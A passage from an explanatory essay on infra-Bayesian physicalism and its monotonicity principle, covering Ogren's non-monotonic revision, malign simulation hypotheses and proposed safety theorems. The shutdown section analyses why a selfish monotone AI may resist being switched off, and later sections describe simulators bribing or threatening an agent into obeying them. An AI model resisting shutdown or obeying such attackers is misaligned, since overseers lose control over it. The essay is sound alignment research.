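This function never falls as α grows, so it obeys the monotonicity principle. The proposition implies that L and L^max have the same worst-case expected value. L^max is at least as high as L everywhere, so its worst case can't be lower. It can't be higher either, because for any contribution in the belief, we can move the weight on each pair (y, α) to the pair (y, β) where L is highest. By Proposition 2.4, the result still belongs to the belief, and its expected loss under L equals the original contribution's expected loss under L^max.

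Kosoy and Appel conclude that designers might as well choose a monotone loss function. The proposition doesn't fully determine how the agent evaluates a policy, because the agent first discards contributions that are inconsistent with the policy. Under the fair counterfactual, a smaller α can require more of the agent's outputs to match the policy, so the agent may discard a contribution that the argument needs.

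*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism's worst-case reasoning, under certain reasonable extra assumptions, rather than from physicalism, and that this makes infra-Bayesianism less applicable. Proposition 3.1 gives this view some support, since it holds for any ordered set of outcomes and doesn't involve computation. But it also requires a belief that can never rule out the worse outcomes, and many credal sets can rule them out. For example, the agent that bet on a coin was certain that the chance of heads was at least 0.4.

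### Red rooms and green rooms

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Program R calculates what the agent does on seeing red, and program G what it does on seeing green. If we ignore cases where the physical world reveals only part of a program's output or a relation between outputs, there are four possibilities. The universe runs neither program, only R, only G, or both. The monotonicity principle requires that

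- L(neither) ≥ L(only R) and L(neither) ≥ L(only G);
- L(only R) ≥ L(both) and L(only G) ≥ L(both).

Running neither program must therefore be the worst case, and running both must be the best, though either may tie with another case. The principle doesn't rank red against green.

Suppose the designers want an agent that enjoys red rooms and suffers in green ones, with the other two cases in between. The last column shows L^max for these invented losses.

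| Programs the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Only R | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only G | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The designers wanted the agent to prefer no experience to seeing only green, but it is indifferent between them. It also gains nothing from avoiding the green room if it sees the red one, because it can't rule out that the universe is running G somewhere else.

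A reader asked Kosoy whether the principle sets a baseline to which the agent adds its own values. She answered that it is only a set of inequalities, and that the agent can have any loss function that satisfies them. For example, each program the universe runs could lower the loss by some amount, and the agent could add these amounts up.

### Death, copies and shutdown

A selfish physicalist agent dies when the physical world no longer depends on what its code would do next. Under the monotonicity principle, no outcome can be worse for it than death, and an extra copy of it can never make things worse. For an agent that cares about more than itself, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about. It also can't object to the creation of a separate world, whatever happens there. These comparisons hold the outputs of programs fixed, but Kosoy doesn't think that letting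 them vary would change these conclusions much.

Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown. Suppose an AI's possible futures have losses between 0.1 and 0.9 when its engineers try to switch it off. If they succeed, its loss under the best-off-copy rule is that of the worst continuation, 0.9. If the AI resists, its loss can't be higher than that, even if the engineers punish it. The engineers can make the AI indifferent to shutdown by ensuring that resistance leads to the worst possible future, but they can't make it prefer shutdown.

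The problem is smaller if another copy of the AI is already certain of a loss of 0.1, because switching off the first copy then changes nothing. An AI that cares only about its user also has no special reason to protect itself, though it may resist being switched off if it expects to serve the user better by staying on.

Many people's preferences seem to violate the principle. Someone may prefer death to extreme suffering, or think it wrong to create a person whose life would contain only misery. Looking back at the theory about a year later, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

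### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

**Humans are not perfect physicalists.** Our ancestors didn't need to be, and it took people centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. Kosoy and Appel suggest that we may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might add a "theory of epiphenomena" to its physics to predict which of several copies it will experience being. A reader proposed that natural selection gave us drives to avoid certain kinds of suffering above almost all else, and that a preference for not existing is a side effect. These ideas might explain why people have such preferences, but an AI that serves people would still need some way to represent those preferences.

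**The formalism is wrong.** Kosoy and Appel describe a simple repair that keeps only the contributions in which the physical world reveals as little as possible, and mixtures of those contributions. They reject it because making a hypothesis more precise could then add possibilities that the vaguer hypothesis excluded, which they expect would interfere with learning.

An agent never experiences its own death, so a prior that doesn't rule things out dogmatically always gives some probability to an afterlife. Suppose death has a loss of 1 if nothing follows and 0.2 if there is an afterlife. An agent that gives the afterlife a probability of 0.3 expects a loss of 0.76 from death, so it prefers death to a life with a loss of 0.9. On this view, people who seem to prefer not existing have a prior biased against believing in death. Similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish.

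For an AI, this makes willingness to be shut down depend on a belief that something will run its code afterwards. An AI that came to doubt this would become less willing to be shut down. Simulators are an obvious candidate for running the code, so the designers would be relying on hypotheses much like those they want the AI to discount.

One response is to accept that the principle is correct, odd consequences included, and revise our values to fit. Kosoy and Appel give no separate argument for doing so. They thought research on monotone agents was worth continuing whichever response was right, because it might lead to a natural theory without the restriction.

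### Would an AI serving a user choose badly?

Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm the principle would do if nobody could remove it. In their toy model, an AI has learned its user's loss function, which concerns events in a cellular automaton, a grid world like the Game of Life. The AI converts this into a physicalist loss by looking for every stretch of the automaton's history that the universe computes. For each stretch, it assumes the worst about whatever the universe doesn't compute. It then counts only the stretch with the lowest loss. They argue that the result would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios, and they name two exceptions.

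The AI may make the wrong choice between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. Kosoy and Appel reply that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. But the AI can make the same mistake when both options will probably turn out well. If the user assigns a loss of 0.1 to a good future, 0.6 to destruction and 1 to a terrible future, the AI still has to treat destruction as if it were as bad as the terrible future.

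| Plan | Possible results | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% good, 10% destruction | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| B | 92% good, 8% terrible | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The user prefers plan A, but the AI chooses plan B, even if nothing has gone wrong beforehand. In this example, the AI compares only the chances of a good future, so it accepts a risk of a terrible future if that risk is even slightly smaller than the risk of destruction.

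The other exception is that the AI may create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. Kosoy and Appel think it would usually have no incentive to do this. Their exception is an AI that serves several users and makes a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities, but the AI would calculate Bob's loss only from the world it made for him.

Even with a single user, uncertainty can give the AI an incentive to make many worlds carelessly. Suppose it can make one world carefully, with a 90 per cent chance that it turns out well, or ten worlds carelessly, each with an independent 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the ten turns out well is about 99.9 per cent. Using the same losses as before, the AI expects a loss of 0.19 from the careful world and about 0.10 from the ten careless ones, so it makes the ten, although about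 five of them will be terrible. Under any monotone loss function, the AI can add such gambles without penalty, because another world can never raise its loss.

Kosoy and Appel claim only that the principle "might not introduce egregious misalignment in practice", and warn that they may have overlooked ways it could fail. They also expect milder problems in designs where the AI imitates people instead of learning a loss function. The two examples suggest that their exceptions would be common for an AI that makes large decisions under uncertainty.

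### The non-monotonic version

Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025 and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. The new version of the theory keeps worst-case beliefs but lets an agent conclude that the universe isn't running a given program.

It starts by defining a computationalist hypothesis, which is a belief Θ about pairs (y, α), with no physical states. As in the original theory, the belief is a convex set of contributions. It must also satisfy two conditions:

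- **Support condition:** its contributions give weight only to pairs in which y belongs to α.
- **Swap condition:** for every function s from Γ to Γ, χ(s∗Θ) ⊆ Θ.

Here s∗ and χ are the same swap and deletion as in the original bridge transform. For example, suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3. If the belief allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}) with weight 1, it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}) with weight 1, because nothing physical reveals which universe is correct. But it may allow (1, {1}) alone. An agent therefore can't be confident of a program's output unless the universe runs the program.

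Kosoy interprets the definition as roughly two requirements. If the output of one program determines whether the universe runs another, the universe must run the first program too. If two programs are logically equivalent, the universe must run both or neither.

In the original theory, if the agent took its beliefs about (y, α), treated α as the physical state and applied the bridge transform again, it had to get exactly the same beliefs back. The new version only requires the result to include the beliefs it started with, so it allows hypotheses under which some programs aren't running.

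Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform. The new conservative bridge transform starts from its output:

1. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if the agent can't enlarge any α or add any weight without leaving the belief.
2. Apply every possible swap to these contributions, delete the inconsistent weight, and include the results.
3. Add all mixtures and limits.
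4. Add every contribution that gives each element the same weight as one of these or less.

Dropping the physical states then leaves a computationalist hypothesis (Proposition 2). The procedure resembles the simple repair that Kosoy and Appel rejected, but step 2 ensures that the result satisfies the swap condition.

In the earlier example with physical states A and B, the liberal transform allowed any probability from 0.3 to 1 that the universe ran the program. Under the conservative transform, every full probability distribution in the belief assigns this a probability of exactly 0.3. The agent with the button also behaves as its designers intended. If it wrecks the computer without knowing P's output, it concludes that the universe isn't running P. Its loss falls from 0.9 to 0.21, including the penalty for pressing the button.

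Such an agent also has a reason not to calculate P's exact output, because doing so would run P. Ogren argues that physicalist agents therefore avoid "mindcrime", harming minds by simulating them in detail. They can instead use rough rules to predict how a mind would respond. He acknowledges that this caution might interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent could ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer.

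### What the new transform keeps and gives up

| Property | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can rule out that a program is running | No | Yes |
| The agent has to act on a monotone loss | Yes | No |
| Applying the transform again changes nothing about computations | Yes | Yes |
| A more precise hypothesis never adds possibilities | Yes | No |

Every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some joint belief about computations and physics (Corollary 1). Intersections, convex hulls and finite weighted mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist (Propositions 5 to 7). The result for mixtures matters because an agent's prior is a weighted mixture. Ogren regards these properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

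He gives a counterexample to the last property in the table. There are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about which universe is correct, the conservative transform gives the pairs (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}), so the physical world gives no information about which universe is correct. If the agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, the transform gives (1, {1}), so the physical world identifies the correct universe. The more precise hypothesis therefore allows a possibility that the vaguer one excluded.

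Complete ignorance about how physics depends on computation thus turns into confidence that it doesn't depend on computation at all. An agent that starts with a vague hypothesis might be certain that a program isn't running and later have to change its mind. The liberal transform never forces the agent to do this, because it never rules the program out.

Kosoy and Appel expected this failure to harm learning, but nobody has yet shown whether it does. Ogren describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap in physicalism. The theory still needs a definition of regret that a physicalist agent can keep low, and proofs that some agent does so. The application to quantum mechanics also needs more work, because several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle.

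### Consequences for malign hypotheses

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions that the flaw behind the covered-camera problem also affects how Cartesian agents judge simulation hypotheses, but offers no new argument about those hypotheses. The new definitions don't change the length of the simulators' laws. If simulators run Kappa's code faithfully and the physical world in their universe depends on its output, both transforms count the code as running. The 50-bit lead in the earlier ledger would therefore stay the same.

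The new version changes which promises and threats can influence Kappa. The best-off-copy rule let simulators win Kappa's cooperation by promising one copy a perfect life. Designers can now choose other rules, such as averaging the losses of copies with different experiences. In this invented example, one universe contains both the original Kappa and a simulated copy, and the simulators keep their word.

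| Simulators' method | Act | Original | Simulated copy | Best-off copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Promise | Attackers' | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Threat | Ordinary | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Threat | Attackers' | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Kappa accepts the promise and ignores the threat if it uses the best-off-copy rule, but does the opposite in both cases if it uses the average.

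Agents that care about others face a similar trade-off. If an agent considers a world of a million suffering people worse than nothing, as many people do, simulators can influence it by threatening to create one. This threat doesn't work on a monotone agent, because extra computations never raise its loss.

For problems where a predictor simulates the agent, Kosoy and Appel once suggested a loss function that counts only the agent's copies in "baseline reality". In the table, this loss function would make Kappa take the ordinary act in both cases. But a physicalist loss depends only on computations, and a faithful simulation runs Kappa's code on the same history as the real world does. A definition of baseline reality would have to distinguish the simulation from the real world by the other computations that each universe runs.

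## How much of this has been proved?

Kosoy and Appel have proved that the bridge transform has the basic properties they wanted, at least for finite sets. They haven't proved that a physicalist agent learns well, or that malign hypotheses lose their advantage over the true one.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bridge transform exists, preserves the original beliefs and is continuous | Theorem (2021, finite sets) |
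| Physicalist and Cartesian evaluations agree when the agent has a real boundary | Theorem (2021, finite sets, with conditions) |
| An agent can rule out that a program is running | Theorems on basic properties (2025), effect on learning unknown |
| A physicalist agent can keep its regret low | Sketch of a simple case |
| Dropping bridge rules speeds up learning | Informal argument |
| Physicalist hypotheses have a natural simplicity prior | Suggestions, no definition |
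| Physicalist intelligence has no upper limit | Outline of a proof |
| Physicalists in the same universe reach similar beliefs | Conjecture, not yet precise |
| Malign hypotheses are not overwhelmingly likely | Informal argument |

The regret theorems of 2024 and 2025 don't change the lower rows, because they concern agents with an ordinary Cartesian boundary. Appel published the article on acausal attacks that he and Kosoy had announced in 2021. It explains informally how simulators could exploit AIXI, which supports the claim that Cartesian agents are vulnerable but not that physicalist agents are safer.

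The restriction to finite sets is a limitation because an agent with no fixed end date has infinitely many possible histories. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel said their unpublished work already covered countable products of finite sets, such as the set of endless bit strings. They later added a reference to work on "profinite" spaces, which are limits of finite ones. Continuity fails in the infinite case, but they think a weaker property, Scott continuity, still holds.

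### Would shorter hypotheses speed up learning?

Kosoy and Appel expect a physicalist to learn faster because its true hypothesis doesn't include a bridge rule. An obvious objection is that the bridge rule adds little error. It took 150 bits in the invented ledger, so it adds at most about 150 bits of error in total under Solomonoff induction's error guarantee.

One reply is that practical learners can need much more time for each extra bit of description. For example, suppose an agent has to enter an n-bit password and may try again after each failure. The password takes only n bits to describe, but finding it takes about 2^n attempts. If the bridge rule were like a password, 150 bits would multiply the learning time by about 10^45.

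The length of the true hypothesis matters much less in some other problems. In one known bound for bandits, regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is the average number of bits the agent has to learn. If Kappa's regret followed the same rule, shortening the true hypothesis from 550 bits to 400 would lower it by about 15 per cent. Nobody has shown whether learning a bridge rule is more like the password game or a bandit problem. The password game probably exaggerates the benefit of a shorter hypothesis, because a wrong password reveals almost nothing, whereas an agent usually gets partial evidence about how its camera works.

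### An intelligence score with no ideal agent

AIXI is the best possible agent relative to its prior. Physicalism has no equivalent yet, so Kosoy and Appel define a score for agents instead. They draw a policy at random from some baseline distribution and ask how likely it is to do at least as well as the agent's own policy:

g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy has a loss no higher than the agent's).

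Suppose an agent has to choose left or right in ten situations, which gives 1,024 possible policies, all equally likely under the baseline. If no other policy does as well as the agent's, g is 10 bits. If half of the 1,024 policies do at least as well, g is 1 bit.

In this example no agent can score above 10, because the random draw always has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the agent's own policy. An unlimited score therefore requires an infinite time horizon. Kosoy and Appel outline a possible proof in which the agent obtains its own source code, then searches by brute force for a policy whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest possible. They list the full proof as future work.

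No agent can have an infinite score under this definition, because the loss depends on the agent's source code and an uncomputable agent like AIXI has none. Kosoy and Appel considered a broader class of agents but ran into a circularity. If a designer rewrites the code to follow a better policy, the agent has to look for a different program in the universe, and the new policy may no longer be the best one for that program.

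Even a proof that g is unbounded wouldn't show that intelligent physicalists resist simulators, because the score measures loss under the agent's prior. If that prior strongly favours a malign hypothesis, an agent can raise its score by obeying the simulators.

### The missing prior

Any statement about the weight of malign hypotheses depends on a simplicity prior, and physicalism doesn't have one. Kosoy, who expects to build one from oracle machines, has discussed two ways to set it up:

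- Give each joint belief about physics and computation a weight according to its length, then apply the bridge transform.
- Drop the physical states and give weights directly to beliefs about which computations the universe runs, keeping only beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged.

Kosoy thought the two methods might be roughly equivalent, but she didn't prove it. The choice between them could change the bit count. The first method penalizes the simulators for the length of their physical laws, while the second penalizes them for the length of the shortest description of the resulting computations. Nobody knows whether the simulators would lead by 50 bits under both.

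A usable prior must also be practical to compute with. The bridge transform takes a lot of computation if the agent applies its definition directly. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, there are 8 computational universes, 256 sets of universes, and 8^8 (about 17 million) ways to swap universes for one another. With ten programs, there are 1,024 universes and 2^1,024 sets. Kosoy and Appel haven't worked out how much of this computation a cleverer method could avoid. Finding a rich prior that an agent can handle efficiently is one of the main problems in Kosoy's agenda, for Cartesian agents as well as physicalists.

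### A bound for cheap experiments

When Filan asked in 2022 which loss bounds the theory provides, Kosoy answered that the 2021 article didn't prove any. She described a simple one that she thought could be proved. Suppose the agent can perform an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, and the experiment adds almost nothing to its loss. The agent should then do about as well as if it had known its universe from the start.

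The reasoning is short. Let ζ_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i and L_i the lowest loss the agent could achieve if it knew that hypothesis was true. Suppose that under every hypothesis the experiment adds at most c to this loss. The agent could perform the experiment first and then follow the best policy for whichever hypothesis it reveals. That plan has an expected loss of at most

Σ ζ_i (L_i + c) = Σ ζ_i L_i + c,

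and the agent picks the policy with the lowest expected loss, so it does at least as well.

This reasoning relies on the fair counterfactual, because false memories of the result could otherwise stop the experiment from separating the universes. Kosoy and Appel hope that a theorem of this kind would justify their definition of the fair counterfactual.

Kosoy described two variants. In the first, the experiment only narrows the possibilities to a class of universes, and the agent does about as well as if it had already known the class. In the second, the agent can run a program on its computer without any loss, and it does about as well as if it had already known the program's output.

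Malign simulators can defeat the main version because no early experiment distinguishes their universe from ours. If Kappa measures the charge of an electron, the simulators show it the result that our universe would give, and they do the same for every other test until they strike. The variant with classes still applies, but the true hypothesis and the malign one are in the same class, so the variant compares Kappa with an agent that knows it is in one of those two universes but not which. That agent would also act on the odds, so Kappa could obey the simulators and still meet the bound.

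Kappa could test the simulators' threat by refusing to do what they want. In the earlier example, refusing (the ordinary act) has a loss of 0.2 in the true world and 1 in the malign one, while obeying has losses of 0.99 and 0. Compared with the better act in each world, refusing adds no loss in the true world but 1 in the malign one, and obeying adds 0.79 in the true world but none in the malign one. The bound requires an experiment that adds little loss under both hypotheses, so neither act qualifies.

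A second difficulty is that the bound limits only the average extra loss over the prior. If that average is at most c, the extra loss in the true universe can be as high as c divided by the true hypothesis's weight. If that weight is 2^−400, the bound guarantees almost nothing about our universe.

Kosoy's later thoughts on learning in physicalism have a similar limit. She considers it impossible in general to learn which physical universe is the true one, because some mistakes are irreversible. An agent with ample computing power can still learn about computations, if running programs has no harmful side effects, and use what it learns to approximate the best plan under its prior. But if the prior favours simulation hypotheses by 50 bits, the best plan may be to obey the simulators.

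### What a theorem against malign hypotheses needs

A useful theorem has to give what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, one that holds for each possible true universe and not just on average over the prior. If the universe were drawn at random from the prior, simulators would be as common as the prior implies, and obeying them would be the right policy on average.

The first half of such a theorem would limit the weight of the attackers. It might read:

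> Let Θ be the true hypothesis, with prior weight w. For every time T, a total prior weight of at most 2^b × w belongs to hypotheses under which the universe runs Kappa's code on the same histories as under Θ until T, and on different histories afterwards.

This wording doesn't require a definition of a simulator or a motive. It covers anything that could imitate our world until a chosen moment, but it also includes harmless rivals, such as a theory of physics that differs from the true one only in experiments nobody has tried yet. These rivals would increase b.

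A limit on weight also limits loss. Let D be the largest difference that Kappa's choice of policy can make to its loss under any of the rival hypotheses, and suppose its choice doesn't matter under the remaining ones. Kappa accepts an extra loss in the true world only if it expects to gain at least as much elsewhere, after weighting, so its extra loss there is at most 2^b × D.

Losses run from 0 to 1, so if D is 1, the limit is useful only when b is negative. At b = 0 the limit is 1, which permits any act. At b = −1 the limit is 0.5, so Kappa can't take the attackers' act, which has an extra loss of 0.79. At b = 50 the limit is useful only if D is below about 10^−15.

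Kosoy and Appel don't claim that b is negative, only that the malign hypotheses aren't overwhelmingly likely. The theorem therefore needs a second half, about an agent that can defer to its user:

> If b is below some stated limit, then with probability at least 1 − p the agent takes no irreversible action that its user would have refused, and it defers to the user at most N times.

"Irreversible" needs a definition too. An irreversible act could be defined as one that raises the lowest loss the agent can still achieve in the true universe by more than some fixed amount. Ordinary regret bounds assume that no such acts exist, so this half can't rely on them.

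| Ingredient | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| A simplicity prior | Suggested constructions |
| A class of attackers | The bridge transform can express which histories a universe runs, but nobody has settled on a class |
| A limit on their weight | The informal argument about bridge rules |
| Protection from irreversible acts | Cohen and Hutter's theorem for Cartesian agents with a mentor |
| A limit on the number of questions | Kosoy's sketch for a Bayesian predictor |
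| A true hypothesis that leaves things out | Infra-Bayesian regret theorems, which have no user and no bridge transform |

Combining these results would be hard because Cohen and Hutter's theorem assumes realizability and Kosoy's sketch doesn't carry over directly to an agent that evaluates whole policies.

It is also unclear which universes the first half could cover. In the worst row of the physicalist ledger, the simulators need no extra bits and b is at least 50, so a theorem that required a smaller b would be false for that universe. A weaker theorem could cover most universes of a given complexity, but it might leave out the influential ones, where the designers need the guarantee.

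A guarantee might also vary with the context. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers estimating a context-dependent bound on risk, with the long-term goal of a probabilistic guarantee for every context. Such a bound could help Kappa's designers even if it was usually weak, as long as it warned them before an irreversible act. But if they calculated it mainly from hypotheses that the simulators dominate, it might be low just before the attack.

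### Matolcsi's criticism and the replies

David Matolcsi, who devised the story about the Oracle and the President, has also criticised Kosoy's theory directly, mainly for its monotonicity principle. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, he argues that the principle comes from infra-Bayesianism's worst-case reasoning. If he is right, designers couldn't avoid it by giving up physicalism and keeping infra-Bayesianism.

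The non-monotonic version of 2025 is the most substantial answer, because it keeps worst-case beliefs but drops the monotonicity principle. But if this version prevents learning, designers would have to choose between an agent that learns and one that can treat suffering as bad.

Matolcsi also doubts that the theory will describe the AIs that matter. He can imagine that the first AIs able to threaten the world won't be very coherent, in which case neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian theory would fit them closely. Kosoy conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type, and physicalism is her best guess at that type. They could both be right, since minds could converge long after the first dangerous AIs appear.

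One reader in the discussion agreed that monotonicity pointed to a fatal problem. He thought physicalism might work as a theory of capable agents if Kosoy stopped trying to build a solution to alignment into it. He also considered one of physicalism's aims impossible. He argued that we can't prevent an AI from believing that a superintelligence is simulating us if it has good reason to, and that we would be no better prepared to fight the simulators than an alien invasion.

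This objection is strong against an atheist prior but weaker against physicalism. Kosoy wants physicalism to remove only the extra credence that comes from a Cartesian point of view. Whether it does so depends on the agreement conjecture, which has not been proved.

### Kosoy's later assessment

About a year after the 2021 article, Kosoy wrote that it was still largely up to date. She had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on its open questions, because she had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits.

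Kosoy and Appel have since marked several of their original questions as answered. They now have an account of quantum mechanics and what Kosoy calls a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to monotonicity. They had also thought that an agent might need to be uncertain about its own source code, which would have added another variable to every hypothesis. They now suspect this is unnecessary because a program can reproduce its own text. Kosoy has renamed the theory "formal computational realism".

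These answers make the theory apply more widely, but they don't supply a prior, a regret bound or an agreement theorem, which are the results that bear most directly on malign hypotheses.

Few outsiders have tested the work. Several readers of the 2021 article said the mathematics had kept them from engaging with it, and one who was interested in the subject said he was too confused by infra-Bayesianism to comment. Kosoy told him that Appel was writing a textbook. In 2023 she said the agenda had made good progress for the hours put into it, but that most of the work remained. She has since said that it still has more problems ready to work on than researchers able to take them up.
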